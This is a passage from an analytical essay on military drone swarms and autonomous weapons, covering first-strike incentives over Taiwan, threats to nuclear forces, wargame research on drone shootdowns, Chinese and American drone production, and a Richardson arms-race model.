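If both sides start with exposed drones, each has a threshold of 25%. If one side then disperses its drones, its own threshold rises to 40% and its opponent's to 50%. A government can therefore make a crisis safer for both sides by hiding its own weapons better, even without an agreement.

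Exposed drones are especially dangerous to own when they are meant to saturate a defense. In the earlier example, ten ships could stop 80 weapons, so 40 drones from a raid of 120 got through. If the ships' side destroyed 40 of those drones on the ground, the ships could stop the remaining 80. Losing a third of the drones would eliminate the whole effect of the attack, so an owner who expected a strike on the warehouses would have a strong reason to launch early.

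The chance of surprise also raises the value of striking first. Small drones need no runway, and a shipping container can hide a launcher. But most cheap drones are slow, so surprise is greatest when the launchers are already close to the target. At 50 metres per second, a drone would take about 43 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point, a distance of 130 km. That is longer than the warning time for some nuclear missiles.

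Dispersing the drones limits losses from a first strike. If Taiwan spread 12,000 drones evenly over 300 sites and China destroyed 60 of the sites, Taiwan would lose 2,400 drones, or a fifth. But drones at 300 sites are harder to guard and update than drones in one warehouse. Moving them out during a crisis could also look like preparation for an attack, so Taiwan would do better to disperse them in peacetime.

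Drones that are cheap to replace should also make a first strike less attractive, because a factory can replace them much faster than a shipyard can replace a destroyer. This advantage matters more in a long war than in the first ten days, and only if the factory survives.

Using drones only for defense does not necessarily remove the pressure to strike first. Even short-range drones that could not threaten the mainland would give China a reason to strike first if they were all stored in one warehouse, because China could destroy them before sending its ships.

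### Whether autonomy favours attack or defence

Scholars have long argued that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. They disagree about whether autonomy helps attackers or defenders. Kallenborn concludes in *Swords and Shields* that the answer depends on what militaries automate, how reliable the automation is and what it costs.

He gives several reasons why autonomous weapons could favour the defender. Most autonomous weapons so far, such as mines and guns that shoot down incoming missiles, have been for close-range defence. A defensive weapon may also be cheaper, because it doesn't have to travel and its designers know where it will be used. Machine vision depends on its training data, so software that recognises a tank on a sunny day may fail in fog or when a tree hides part of the tank. The defender usually controls the ground and can arrange it to cause such failures.

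His example of unreliability is the Uran-9, a Russian uncrewed combat vehicle that performed badly in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. But operators steered it by remote control, and one of its faults was a shorter control range than the Russians expected. Its failure is therefore better evidence about how uncrewed vehicles perform in unfamiliar places than about the reliability of autonomous ones.

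Swarms could also help an attacker by overwhelming air defences and clearing the way for crewed aircraft. Autonomous vehicles could carry supplies to an advancing army. Kallenborn also points out that a defensive weapon can serve an offensive plan. For example, Chinese interceptor drones that protected an invasion fleet from Taiwan's drones would help China to invade.

The war in Ukraine supports the view that drones favor the defender along a front, since both armies take heavy losses from them when crossing open ground. But drones that help the defender could still encourage a first strike. Taiwan's drones might be excellent at stopping a landing, and China might still be tempted to attack them in their warehouses. Crisis stability depends on how much a side gains by moving first, and this depends more on where the drones are than on whether they are better at taking ground or holding it.

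### Force without crews

Autonomy could also raise *F*, because a leader who risks no pilots may find it easier to order a raid. If *F* rose from −40 to −30 while *S* stayed at −50, the threshold would fall from 80% to 60%.

However, the loss of a drone may provoke less retaliation than the loss of a crew. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran the experiment described earlier, in which some teams lost a crewed aircraft and others a drone. His paper *Wargame of Drones* (2022) opens with two real incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone in Turkish airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

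The two cases differ in more than the presence of a crew, so he ran seven games in which only that varied. The 28 players had military experience, and half knew air defence or drone operations. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died.

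All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give those three the crewed aircraft. Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

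The recorded discussions suggest that anger was part of why the teams differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one proposed sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off." Two of the three teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could have led to more fighting. Yet most of the discussion in all the games concerned practical aims such as preventing further attacks, so anger was probably not the only reason.

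Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, from doing nothing to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

After losing a drone in the games, one team still threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. It also planned to send fighter jets to escort later drone flights, which would have put pilots back in danger. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation.

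His later work, *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025), centres on the same trade-off. He finds that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force, though these confrontations have often stayed small. He argues that drones also reduce escalation by collecting intelligence that can avert a conflict, and that a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. Lin-Greenberg is more cautious than his publisher, which says his findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he calls the trends "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and warns of moral hazard, because leaders who think drones are cheap may get into more confrontations.

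This restraint may not hold as well for swarms. The games involved one unarmed drone, American players and an opponent whose moves the researcher had scripted. Lin-Greenberg expects harsher responses if repeated losses weaken a military's ability to operate, particularly one with a small drone fleet. If China destroyed most of Taiwan's drones in a warehouse at night, it might kill nobody, but Taiwan would lose much of its defence against invasion. Its leaders would probably respond more forcefully than they would to the loss of one Predator.

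### The drone Iran shot down in 2019

The best-known real case nearly led to an American attack. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone, which had cost about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. In accounts collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2019), Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the American commander said it was about 34 km from the nearest Iranian land.

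President Trump prepared strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone." He had said earlier that having an American on board "would have made a big, big difference."

Accounts differ on how close the strikes came. An official said that planes were already in the air. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reports that Trump denied this, saying he had not given final approval and the planes would have taken off soon.

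The head of Iran's aerospace force also claimed credit for restraint, saying Iran could have shot down an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board but chose not to. *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reports that an American official confirmed a P-8 had been in the area, in international airspace, but the US Navy says the type carries a crew of nine. If Iran did choose between the two aircraft, shooting down the drone let it make its point without killing anyone. But Iran had a strong incentive to claim restraint afterwards, and its figure of 35 people makes its account less convincing.

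The absence of American deaths probably helped prevent the strikes, since Trump said as much before and after his decision. He also had other reasons for restraint. He suspected that someone "loose and stupid" had fired without proper authority, and he said he wanted to get out of endless wars. The United States still responded with more sanctions and, according to Lin-Greenberg, a cyberattack.

The weeks before the shootdown also fit his warning that drones are tempting targets. Iran had fired at another American drone on 13 June and missed, and the Houthis in Yemen had shot one down a week earlier. The United States did not respond with an airstrike to any of these three attacks in two weeks, though it very nearly did after the third.

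### Swarms against nuclear forces

Between nuclear powers, the main deterrent to a first strike is the other side's second-strike force. If each side can devastate the other even after being attacked, *F* is almost as bad as *S*. With *P* = 0, *F* = −95 and *S* = −100, the threshold is 95%. If one side's swarms could destroy most of the other's nuclear weapons before launch, the attacker's *F* might improve to −40, and its threshold would fall to 40%.

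Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how conventionally armed swarms might create this danger. Drones could search for mobile missile launchers and their command posts. They could jam or destroy air defences to open a path for bombers and missiles. They could also accompany the missiles and help them survive missile defences. At sea, underwater, surface and flying drones could search for and attack submarines together.

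Johnson adds that swarms could protect nuclear forces as well as threaten them, for example as decoys or obstacles to incoming missiles. But a state that feared a disarming strike would worry that the attacker's swarms might destroy most of its missiles and then help to stop the few it managed to launch.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still send its location to a weapon, and that the launcher can move while the weapon is on its way. For example, a drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 minutes to cover 300 km, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 km/h could get 67 km away. But if an armed drone in the swarm finds the launcher from 5 km away, it can attack within 100 seconds at the same speed and keep the launcher in view.

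A swarm that both searches and attacks could therefore remove much of the delay. But it would have to survive for hours over enemy territory with enough fuel and working sensors, and it would have to find nearly every launcher. If a country has 100 launchers and the swarm has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, about five will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. A single surviving launcher could destroy a city, so few leaders would take that risk unless they thought nuclear war was coming anyway.

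Drones could search for a missile submarine in far smaller numbers at a strait than in the open sea. Suppose a submarine left port five days ago at 10 km/h, and an underwater drone can detect it from 2 km away. The submarine could be anywhere within 1,200 km of the port. Even if half of that circle is land, watching the rest all at once would take about 180,000 drones. But if the submarine has to pass through a strait 200 km wide, a line of 50 drones could cover the gap.

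The specialists whom Johnson cites disagree about whether drones could find submarines. Sceptics say drones' sensors cannot reliably detect a deeply submerged submarine, batteries limit how far and how long the drones can search, and the ocean is too large to search. Others reply that the drones do not need to watch the whole ocean. John Gower, a British rear admiral, thinks a fairly even spread of sensors could be enough for a workable search plan, and drones could also wait where submarines leave port. Following a submarine afterwards would be harder, because drones with the range to do it are too slow.

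Cutting the detection range from 2 km to 200 metres raises the number of drones needed to 500 for the line across the strait and 18 million for the open-ocean search. The drones would also have to stay in place for months and report what they detected, although radio hardly works underwater. Horowitz concludes that even watching the known routes of British and Chinese submarines would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

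Johnson's most important argument is that swarms could be destabilising even if none of this worked. China has far fewer missile submarines than the United States or Russia. If American drones hunted only China's conventionally armed submarines, Chinese commanders might still fear for the nuclear-armed ones and might feel they had to use their weapons before losing them.

The argument is plausible but difficult to test, because technical evidence that the submarines are safe would not refute it. But the Chinese navy can check such fears by measuring how often its own drones find its own submarines. If the drones usually fail, commanders have some reason to stay calm.

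Attacks on systems used for both conventional and nuclear missions are probably a more immediate danger. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2026 Texas National Security Review roundtable on new technologies, warns that a state could mistake an attack on its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear forces if the two share satellites, communications or launch vehicles. In a war over Taiwan, American drones might hunt the mobile launchers of Chinese conventional missiles. If the drones could not tell these from nuclear launchers, they might destroy part of China's second-strike force even though no one had ordered it.

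The essay also describes an opposite mistake. An attacker might think it safe to destroy nuclear weapons with conventional ones, because the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The attacker might be right, but if not, would find out too late.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Drones have already destroyed part of a nuclear force. In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks hidden inside Russia. They struck bombers at several airfields, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Russia no longer makes the main types of bomber involved, so it could not easily replace them.

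Russia's published nuclear policy allows nuclear use after an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. President Putin told President Trump by telephone that Russia would have to respond, but the actual response was conventional. Within days, Russia fired large numbers of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities, as it had often done before. According to *Introduction*, deep strikes with new weapons have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in this war.

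Russia's restraint is encouraging evidence, but Russia had several reasons for it that might not apply elsewhere. It still had nuclear missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines, so losing some bombers barely affected its ability to retaliate. The bombers had also been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them an ordinary military target. And Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. If American drones destroyed several of China's few missile submarines, none of these reasons would apply as strongly.

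Spiderweb also weakens the case that short-range drones are harmless to distant bases. A drone with a range of 15 km cannot fly from Taiwan to the mainland, but someone could carry it there in a truck or a ship. Smuggling thousands of them into China would be very difficult, but a hundred might be enough against aircraft parked in the open.

Even a few unexplained drones near a strategic base now cause more worry. In November 2025 Belgian authorities reported drones over Kleine-Brogel, an air base where the United States is widely believed to store nuclear bombs. The next month French authorities reported drones near Île Longue, the home port of France's missile submarines. Such drones may belong to hobbyists or to a foreign intelligence service, and some sightings turn out to be aircraft or stars. Guards often cannot tell which at the time.

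These incidents occurred in peacetime, when a leader's estimate of *q* is close to zero and a suspicious drone would not raise it much. During a crisis, the same drone could look like the start of an attack. Shelters for aircraft and better defences around bases would reduce the danger by limiting the damage from a real attack and giving commanders less reason to rush to respond to a false alarm.

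### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. So far this is only a prediction.

Suppose an automatic system could launch a country's missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles arrived. The country would be more likely to be able to retaliate, but there would be a small risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. With invented numbers, the system might raise the chance of being able to retaliate from 99% to 99.5% for a country with well-hidden submarines, and from 40% to 80% for a country with a few exposed missiles. The risk of a mistaken launch is the same for both, but only the second country would gain much from the system.

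Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of their nuclear forces. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects more interest from countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Authoritarian governments may have another motive, because a machine cannot refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime.

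Russia does not fit the theory well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is reasonable, but it is separate from doubt about the ability to retaliate. If either concern can lead to risky uses of AI, a secure second-strike force is less of a safeguard than the theory suggests.

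Some uses of AI could make a vulnerable state safer. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to check the warning. Uncrewed submarines that stay at sea for months might be harder to destroy than a few crewed ones that regularly return to port. Horowitz accepts this possibility, but notes that most states would hesitate to put nuclear weapons on a vessel with nobody on board to control them.

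Johnson is much more pessimistic than Horowitz about AI, but both expect a state that doubts its second-strike force to be more willing to use autonomous systems within it. If American swarms became good enough at finding mobile launchers to worry China, but not good enough to destroy them all, China might respond by adopting a launch-on-warning policy or giving software a larger role in detecting an attack. The United States would then face a greater risk of nuclear war by mistake, and it still could not safely rely on its swarms to disarm China.

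### When conventional defences replace nuclear threats

Drones could also make nuclear war less likely by giving the weaker side another way to defend itself. A government that can stop an invasion with drones has less need for nuclear threats like those of the Eisenhower administration, which could draw it into a nuclear war. *Introduction* makes a similar point about accurate long-range conventional weapons, which give leaders ways to respond without using nuclear weapons.

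Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nuclear-armed defender has a 60% chance of losing a conventional war and would use nuclear weapons in half the cases where it was losing. Its chance of using them is then 30%. If drones reduce its chance of losing to 20%, its chance of using nuclear weapons falls to 10%.

Better conventional defences make the attacker more likely to lose, and if it also has nuclear weapons, its leaders may threaten to use them to avoid a humiliating defeat. In the example, the attacker's chance of losing has risen from 40% to 80%. If it would use nuclear weapons in one in ten of those cases, the risk from the attacker rises from 4% to 8%, but the total risk still falls from 34% to 18%. If it would use them in half of those cases, the risk from the attacker rises from 20% to 40%, and the total stays at 50%. Better conventional defences therefore reduce the nuclear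 danger only if the attacker is less willing than the defender to use nuclear weapons when it is losing.

There is good reason to expect this in many wars, because a defender may be fighting for its survival, while a defeated attacker can usually go home. But during the war in Ukraine, according to *Introduction*, the Biden administration was seriously concerned in autumn 2022 that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons, even though Russia was the attacker. The worry was greatest while Russia's army was losing ground.

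In a war over Taiwan, any nuclear threats from the defending side would come from the United States, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. If drones could sink the invasion fleet, American leaders would have less reason to consider such threats, but Chinese leaders would have more, especially if they believed that defeat meant losing Taiwan for good or losing power at home. The danger would be worse if American drones were also destroying launchers on the mainland, since the Chinese might then fear for their nuclear forces while losing the war. If the drones attacked only ships in the strait, China's leaders could at least accept defeat without that fear.

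## Arms racing and whether the advantage lasts

Cheap drones are an awkward way to make up for China's greater numbers, because China can probably build more drones than any other country. An industry association estimates that companies based in China control 90% of the world market for consumer drones.

### Chinese orders and factories

Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* reports a claim by a representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese manufacturer, that the government had ordered almost a million light one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026. The representative also said the company was turning other customers away. The figure is hard to verify, and it comes from one person describing their own company's success.

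The claimed order for a million drones seems large compared with China's estimated spending. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) quotes a Chinese financial report that forecast military drone purchases growing from about $840 million in 2023 to more than $1.4 billion a year by the end of the 2021–2025 plan. A million drones would use up $1.4 billion, about a year's spending, even at $1,400 each, which is under a third of the price the Pentagon has been paying for small attack drones. The order may cover several years, the drones may be very cheap, or one of the figures may be wrong. The spending estimate is weak because it assumes that China spends the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does.

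Even if the order is real, a million drones is not an extraordinary number. The US Army plans to buy at least that many, according to The War Zone's *Army Sets Out To Buy A Million Drones By 2028*. Ukraine would make a million in about five weeks at the rate its president claims. China's ability to increase production during a war probably matters more than any one order.

China could also use drones that civilians already own. *The Air-Land Littoral* (2026), a US Army blog post by the analyst Dorsel Boyer, argues that China's civilian industry adds to the supply of drones its army could use at low altitude. In *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare*, Gertz describes a 2025 paper in which two Chinese officers foresee mobilising civilian drones, which they say need only minor modifications. Gertz puts the number of civilian drones in the millions.

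Most small civilian drones could not cross the Taiwan Strait, so China would have to bring them over by ship. Better batteries could change this, and China leads the world in making them. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, also found a data link on sale with a range of 100 km, far more than most civilian users need, though the extra range is useful only if nobody jams the link.

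### From 48 drones to one operator with 96

Chinese engineers have been testing swarms since before the Pentagon announced Replicator. In a test that Chinese researchers described in 2020, the state-owned electronics company CETC used a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones, and released others from a helicopter. By May 2021, CETC had a launcher for up to 200. That July, state television showed an amphibious brigade using a swarm of small drones before a practice landing on an island, but did not say how many. A Chinese magazine later wrote that some of the drones scouted, some jammed and some made suicide attacks.

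CETC now claims that one person can control 96 drones. Its engineers said on state television in 2026 that, with no signal, the drones "still know how to complete the mission together". At 20 seconds per decision, one operator would need 32 minutes to approve an attack by each of the 96 drones. If one person does control that many, the operator would probably approve groups of targets or an area instead.

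CETC has little reason to invent difficulties, so its account of them is more credible than its boasts. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, summarises an article by the company's research institute. The institute considers swarms of identical drones mature. It says that mixed groups of air, land and sea drones still struggle under jamming, that swarms need to get better at detecting small targets against a cluttered background, and that tactics against an opponent who adapts are still exploratory. It also complains of duplicated projects and too much hype, and warns that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being useful in combat.

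Hively (2026), in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, reports that a Chinese team set a world record with 116 underwater drones. Keeping that many drones together without reliable radio is difficult, but the record does not show that they could find a submarine.

### What Chinese officers write about Taiwan

Ditter concludes that China is developing autonomous swarms for an invasion or a blockade of Taiwan. His study is the best public guide to what the Chinese military wants swarms for. He read Chinese military journals, technical journals and state media, mostly from 2020 to 2024. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, published the study in July 2025 and revised it that October.

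In 2020, authors at China's National University of Defense Technology divided an invasion into three phases and proposed uses for swarms in each. While the fleet crossed, drones spread out around it would watch for attacks. During the landing, drones would distract the defenders' radars from the main force, jam them and strike hidden strongpoints. Once troops were ashore, drones would clear obstacles and lead the most dangerous assaults. Several of these tasks would directly threaten the hidden launch crews on whom Taiwan's hellscape plan depends.

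In 2024, a team led by a Chinese army engineer simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed aircraft and missiles. They found that the force could control the island and its waters once it was large and varied enough, but that adding more or better drones beyond that point did not necessarily help. The simulation is weak evidence that a blockade would succeed, because the team chose how well the defenders fought. But it suggests that Chinese planners do not assume that adding drones always helps.

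Chinese authors also worry about being on the receiving end. One article cites American simulations in which an average of 2.8 out of eight drones got through the defences of a US destroyer. Its authors took this as evidence that swarms can attack warships, and Chinese warships would have a similar problem. Writers in a technical journal said in 2024 that the navy was "in urgent need" of a fast, cheap defence against small drones and uncrewed boats. Another article from that year proposed defending a target in four stages:

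| Swarm's distance from its target | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| More than 200 km | Track the swarm by satellite and radar, and hit its launch sites with long-range artillery |
| 200 to 50 km | Jam or deceive the drones' communications, and fire air defence missiles |
| 50 to 5 km | Use microwaves, lasers, anti-aircraft guns and armed drones |
| Less than 5 km | Fire guns and directed energy weapons in large volumes, and hide the target with smoke and decoys |

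This four-stage defense works best against a swarm that comes from far away. If Taiwan launched its drones from hidden sites 60 km from the fleet, the Chinese ships would be unable to use the first stage or most of the second. American drones flying from distant bases would have to pass through all four. Taiwan's location therefore gives its drones an advantage over American ones, even if they are the same model.

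Journal articles show what officers are interested in but not what their units can do. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a paper by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), argues that China's long investment in swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably distorting what it learns from current wars. A likely example is a Chinese journal among Ditter's sources that credits "drone swarm assault tactics" with turning the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, although Azerbaijan mostly used drones that people controlled one at a time.

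### American and Taiwanese output, and Chinese parts

The Pentagon is trying to build up a drone industry while removing China from its supply chain. In *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*, Brest (2026) reports that the Pentagon's second Drone Dominance order, for 60,000 drones, was the first to forbid Chinese battery packs and Chinese brushless motors, the small electric motors that turn the propellers. If each drone has four propellers, the manufacturers need 240,000 motors from outside China.

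Replacing Chinese parts makes it harder to buy large numbers of drones cheaply. The Pentagon paid about $5,000 per drone in its first two orders. It now hopes to buy about 300,000 for $1.1 billion in total, which leaves roughly $3,100 for each of the remaining 210,000. Manufacturers would have to cut prices by more than a third while giving up their cheapest suppliers.

Relying on Chinese drone parts is dangerous because China could stop selling them in a crisis, just when American factories wanted to produce more. Factories would then have to stop production once they ran out of motors. Buying a large reserve of Chinese motors in peacetime would be a cheap temporary solution, but it would take business from the new American suppliers that the ban is meant to encourage.

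Taiwan has less money and less time. Its Cabinet asked for 208,200 one-way attack drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats. In August 2026 the legislature passed the opposition's version of the bill, which provides NT$240 billion (about $7.3 billion) over six years but doesn't specify how many drones or boats to buy, according to ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*. The law caps spending at NT$40 billion a year unless legislators raise the limit, which is less than the NT$42.1 billion the defence ministry had already planned to spend in 2027.

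The Cabinet's request would have averaged almost 35,000 attack drones a year over six years, at least three times Taiwan's estimated annual output of small drones. The opposition's emphasis on domestic industry has some merit, since Taiwan would need its own factories during a long blockade. But in an invasion Taiwan would depend on drones it had already stockpiled, which a factory subsidy does not provide.

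Taiwan still buys its longer-range drones from the United States. The day the bill passed, Taiwan announced an $847 million contract for 1,554 Altius attack drones and 478 reconnaissance drones. The attack drones can fly up to 160 km, far enough to hit ships off the Chinese coast. The contract averages about $417,000 per aircraft, enough to buy more than 80 of the Pentagon's small drones, though the price may include other equipment.

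### Richardson's model of an arms race

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson developed a simple model of arms races between the world wars. Call the two sides' forces *x* and *y*. Each side adds weapons according to the same rule:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here *k* is how strongly a side reacts to the other's weapons, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it, and *g* is what it would build even if the other side had no weapons. For example, China's wish to take Taiwan would add to its *g*.

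When the two sides are identical, *y* equals *x*, and growth stops when (k − a)x + g = 0. Both forces therefore settle at:

x = g ÷ (a − k)

This works only if *a* is greater than *k*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* = 10, *k* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8. Each side then settles at 10 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or about 33 thousand drones. At that level, fear of the enemy and the side's own ambitions would add almost 27 thousand drones a year, and cost would remove the same number.

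Cheap drones reduce *a*. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, each side settles at 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100. Cutting the restraint by a quarter triples both forces, and neither side gains on the other. If *a* falls to 0.5 or below, the forces grow without limit. The race also takes longer to settle as *a* approaches *k*. The two sides close half the remaining distance to their final level in about 2.3 years when *a* = 0.8, and in almost seven years when *a* = 0.6.

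China and its opponents are not identical. If China builds more cheaply and has a restraint of 0.4, while the other side stays at 0.8, China settles at about 186 and the other side at about 129. The race still has a limit because the product of the two restraints, 0.32, is greater than k², which is 0.25. The other side's costs did not change, but it ends up with almost four times as many drones as in the first example and still has fewer than China.

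The Chinese writing that Ditter collected contains some evidence for both *k* and *g*. A 2021 article in a Chinese military journal called for faster work on swarms because of the "realistic threat" from American progress, which is a reaction to the other side (*k*). The plans for landing on Taiwan would exist without American drones (*g*). On the American side, Hicks justified Replicator by pointing to China's ships and missiles, so she was reacting to Chinese mass in general. But nobody has measured either quantity for drones, and Richardson regarded his equations as a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think.

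The model also treats all drones alike. A drone that can reach only a Taiwanese beach should alarm China less than one that can reach a Chinese port, so *k* depends on what each side buys. Both sides react to what they believe the other has, so a manufacturer's claim about a million drones can speed up the race even if it is false.

Another omission is the need to keep stored drones up to date. If a military has to replace or update much of its stock every year, cost restrains it more than the purchase price alone would. This could limit a race in cheap drones, though both sides would have to keep paying to maintain their current strength.

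Finally, the model covers only the number of weapons and does not predict whether war will occur. Two large forces of well-hidden drones could be safer than two small ones kept in exposed warehouses.

### Why autonomy is easy to copy

The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and its lead in precision weapons lasted for decades. A lead in autonomous drones would probably be shorter. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make, and other governments can monitor their production fairly easily. Making a drone autonomous requires a camera, a small computer and software. Many civilian products contain cameras and small computers, and copying the software costs almost nothing.

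If a company spends $100 million on software that recognises ships, the cost per drone is $100,000 for 1,000 drones but $100 for a million. A large producer therefore gains more from the same software. Anyone who steals it avoids the development cost, and an army that recovers an unexploded drone may find a copy inside. One Chinese officer in Ditter's study warned of this danger and recommended stronger encryption, with different codes for different parts of a swarm.

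Even a small company can now sell part of this technology. Hosford found a firm in Xuzhou advertising a module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on an ordinary quadcopter with 10-inch propellers. He doubts it has a civilian market. The advertisement does not show how well the module works, but a buyer could try it without a national research programme.

Russia has shown how quickly an army can adopt existing technology. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a notice of a CSIS report, says Russia takes existing AI tools, tests them in combat and spreads the ones that work across its forces. An analyst quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Russia has formed a "learning community" with China, Iran, North Korea and possibly others. The technology has not been limited to the largest military powers, since Turkey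 had already built the Kargu-2 drones that the United Nations reported in Libya.

There is less evidence about armed groups. In 2018, 13 small drones attacked a Russian base in Syria, and a Chinese journal that Ditter cites attributes the attack to ISIS. The attack shows that a group without an air force can send several drones at once, but not that the drones selected targets or coordinated. An armed group could buy a recognition module more easily than it could collect the images needed to make the software reliable, but it might care less about mistakes.

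Target recognition is likely to spread faster than swarming because a single drone can use it and a buyer can add it to an existing model. Coordination under jamming needs many drones with compatible radios and a lot of testing, and even CETC says parts of it remain unsolved. Many countries could therefore have drones that attack without human approval before they have swarms that work well.

Stolen software goes out of date. An army that copies a months-old program may find that its enemy has already changed the decoys and jammers the program was built to handle. To keep an advantage, an army would have to improve its software faster than others can copy it.

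### Whether the race favours Beijing

The Belfer Center expects Replicator to worsen the security dilemma between the United States and China, and thinks a race in autonomous weapons "could ultimately favor Beijing". It cites China's industrial capacity, its strength in commercial drones, its lower production costs and its "consistent disregard for international law". The first three reasons are strong. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States.

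The legal reason is less convincing, because political control may slow China down more than law slows the United States. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), writers in the Chinese army's newspaper have argued that drone warfare moves too fast for the army's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. In the second part of Gertz's column, the analyst Arostegui says allied forces could have a "decisive speed advantage" over Chinese units held up by political oversight and ethical reviews.

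But the political control that slows China's human commanders could also make autonomous weapons more attractive to its leaders. The Communist Party might trust software more than it trusts its officers, because leaders in Beijing could set the target types, area and time themselves, without the risk that an ambitious or disloyal captain would reinterpret the order.

One reply to the Belfer Center is that Taiwan needs fewer drones than China's factories can make. Suppose it has to hit 100 ships with ten drones each, and 5% of its drones get through. It then needs 20,000, and this number does not change if China buys another million drones for fighting ashore. It changes a great deal if China improves its defences. If Chinese interceptor drones reduced the share that got through to 0.5%, Taiwan would need 200,000, almost as many as its Cabinet requested. (These numbers are invented.)

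The argument also assumes an invasion. In a blockade, the large, slow ships at risk would be merchant ships bringing fuel to Taiwan, and China could be the side that needed only enough drones to hit them. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that swarms can make offensives effective again when commanders have a clear plan for using them. The advantage drones have given defenders in Ukraine may not last.

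Others reply that skill matters more than output. Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* concludes that adopting drones throughout an army matters more than acquiring them. In an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers faced a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, and the Ukrainians excelled. Their performance is good evidence that experience is valuable, but it was Ukraine's experience, not the US Army's. The US Army has since decided to phase out a specialised drone unit that it created less than a year earlier.

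China has not fought a large war since 1979, so it has to learn from other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) examines how quickly the Chinese military turns observations from Ukraine into training, purchases and new equipment. *Authoritarian Learning*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes a division of labour in which Russia contributes battlefield improvisation and China contributes industrial capacity. The United States could form a similar partnership with Ukraine, whose lessons are at least as good, but it would still have to build the factories.

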